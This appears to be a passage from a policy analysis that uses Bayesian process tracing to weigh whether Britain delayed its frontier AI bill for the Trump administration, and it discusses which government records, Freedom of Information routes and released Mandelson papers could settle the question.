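Before looking at the evidence, a reader could reasonably put the probability that the bill was delayed to accommodate the Trump administration at 40% if they think British governments usually take care not to annoy a new American president, or at 20% if they have noticed how often promised bills run late for ordinary reasons.

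That choice affects the result more than all the public evidence in the example. Together, the three items multiply the odds by about 2.1, while starting at 40% instead of 20% multiplies them by about 2.7. So two people could agree on every ratio and still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false.

The 25% is the most questionable figure. If the claim is false, Trump's victory may still have been a contributing cause or a pretext, and in either case a Labour source might have told the Guardian much the same story. With 50% in place of 25%, the evidence raises the probability only from 40% to about 41%.

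Adding another 2.4 for each outlet that repeated the Guardian's story would also be a mistake, because those outlets relied on the same sources. The government gave some of its non-answers in response to that story, so the story and the non-answers are not fully independent evidence.

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) give guidelines for using Bayes' rule in this kind of research. They caution that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they see the method as useful for finding exactly where people disagree. Here, people disagree mainly about how careful British ministers are with American presidents and how much an anonymous source can know about a minister's motives.

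The starting probability would matter far less if someone found a good document, such as a note showing that the consultation was ready and that only Washington held it up. If such a note were 20 times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, finding it would raise the 58% to about 96% and the 34% to about 91%.

### The records that could settle it

Several kinds of record could contain such evidence, and each would help to separate different explanations.

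- Cabinet committee letters. A minister who wants to publish a consultation normally writes to colleagues for their agreement, and they reply with any objections. An objection from the Treasury about investment would point to growth policy, and one from the Foreign Office to Washington. If Kyle never asked for agreement, the paper was probably not ready.
- DSIT submissions from November 2024 to February 2025. A submission is a note in which officials set out a minister's options and recommend one. The most valuable would date from between 13 January, when the government published its spring date, and 11 February, when Vallance would not repeat it.
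- Embassy correspondence. Telegrams and meeting notes would show whether any American official complained about the bill. If a full set contained no complaint, that would nearly rule out a formal demand, but ministers could still have been anticipating one.
- Drafts of the consultation. In July 2025 the government told the Lords that it was preparing a consultation "to gather views on the proposals", according to Hansard, so there should be drafts. Their dates would show when the paper was ready, if it ever was, and whether officials softened the testing duty after the American election.
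- Memoirs and diaries. Kyle, Starmer or Mandelson could explain what happened, but each would have a reputation to protect. A diary entry from the time would be worth more than a recollection years later.

The dates of the papers may matter as much as their content. A warning about Trump would suggest a cause of the delay if it was in the submission that led to the decision, but a pretext if officials added it after ministers had already agreed to wait.

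### How the papers could become public

Anyone can ask a department for its papers under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the department should normally reply within 20 working days. The papers on the frontier AI bill fall under two of the Act's main exemptions. Section 35 covers the making of government policy and communications between ministers, including Cabinet committee letters. Section 27 covers information that could harm relations with another country or that a foreign government supplied in confidence.

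Under both exemptions, officials must weigh the public interest in releasing a paper against the harm. However, they can generally refuse outright to release information that another government gave them in confidence if someone could sue over its release as a breach of confidence. Someone who is refused can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. Departments often argue that officials need a private space to develop policy, an argument that weakens once ministers have made a decision. Ministers have never formally abandoned the frontier AI bill, so a department can keep saying that the policy is still in development.

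Obtaining government papers by request can be slow. DSIT took from 8 April to 5 June 2025 to answer a request for papers on Kyle's early meetings with technology companies, and then sent only a partial release, according to its *Tech Industry meetings* (2025).

Anyone requesting the files on the bill must now first work out which department holds them, because Burnham's government split DSIT's responsibilities across three (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026, *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*).

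Departments must transfer the records they select for permanent preservation to the National Archives after 20 years, unless they get permission to keep them longer. Papers on this decision are due for transfer around 2045. The exemption from disclosure for policy-making lapses after 20 years, but the one for international relations does not, so any evidence of an unfinished bill or a Treasury objection should become public before any evidence of an American complaint.

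### What the Mandelson papers have produced

Parliament can obtain government papers much faster. The Commons obtained the Mandelson papers through a "humble address", a motion asking the King to order the government to hand over documents, which it passed in February 2026. The government has since published three batches, in March, June and November. The June batch came to about 1,500 pages, and Tax Policy Associates' *Humble address* (2026) made them searchable by word, sender and date.

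Nobody seems to have reported finding a message about the frontier AI bill. In the most relevant exchange to emerge so far, on 8 February 2025, two days before he became ambassador, Mandelson told Kyle that his coming speech would "benefit from more positive language about AI up front", before the material on security. Kyle replied that he would act on the advice, according to the BBC's *Key messages between Mandelson and ministers*. Kyle gave the speech in Munich six days later and opened with innovation.

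The exchange took place in the same four weeks in which ministers stopped giving a date for the consultation. It shows that Mandelson, Britain's next ambassador to Washington, was influencing how Kyle talked about AI, and that Kyle readily took his advice. But Mandelson was commenting on the tone of a speech, and the published quotations do not mention the bill or the Trump administration. In process-tracing terms, the exchange is another "straw in the wind", weak evidence that fits either a wish to accommodate Washington or simply a wish to promote growth.

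The search for papers was not designed to find evidence about the bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026), departments looked for direct exchanges between Mandelson and ministers, senior political advisers or officials ranked director general or above. Most officials who work on a bill day to day are more junior, so the search would have missed anything the embassy sent only to them.

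The government also sent more than 300 documents to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to agree on redactions. One is an email that Mandelson sent to Downing Street on 21 February 2025, three days before the Guardian's story. It contains a table comparing American and British positions issue by issue, but asterisks replace much of the text. The headings still visible elsewhere in the email include Ukraine and defence. The table may or may not have covered AI.

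The papers reveal more about what Mandelson wanted. In September 2024, before his appointment, he wrote to Vallance that he doubted Britain would stay far enough ahead in AI. He blamed the shortage of very large British companies more than government policy, so regulation was evidently not his main worry then. When he left Washington a year later, he called the technology partnership with America "my personal pride and joy" in a farewell email quoted in Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson's role in UK-US tech deal* (2026). Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and the law, wants the government to disclose his part in negotiating the partnership.

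The last batch, on 26 November 2026, contained 32 documents. Most of the titles listed by the Cabinet Office concern Mandelson's appointment, security vetting and departure, and none mentions AI legislation. One item is an April 2025 exchange with American officials, which Cole reports was about alternatives to the World Trade Organization. Mandelson proposed that one of the officials have lunch with a former trade colleague of his, and said it would be best to keep this "under the radar". If anyone discussed the AI bill at an informal meeting like that, there may be no record of it.
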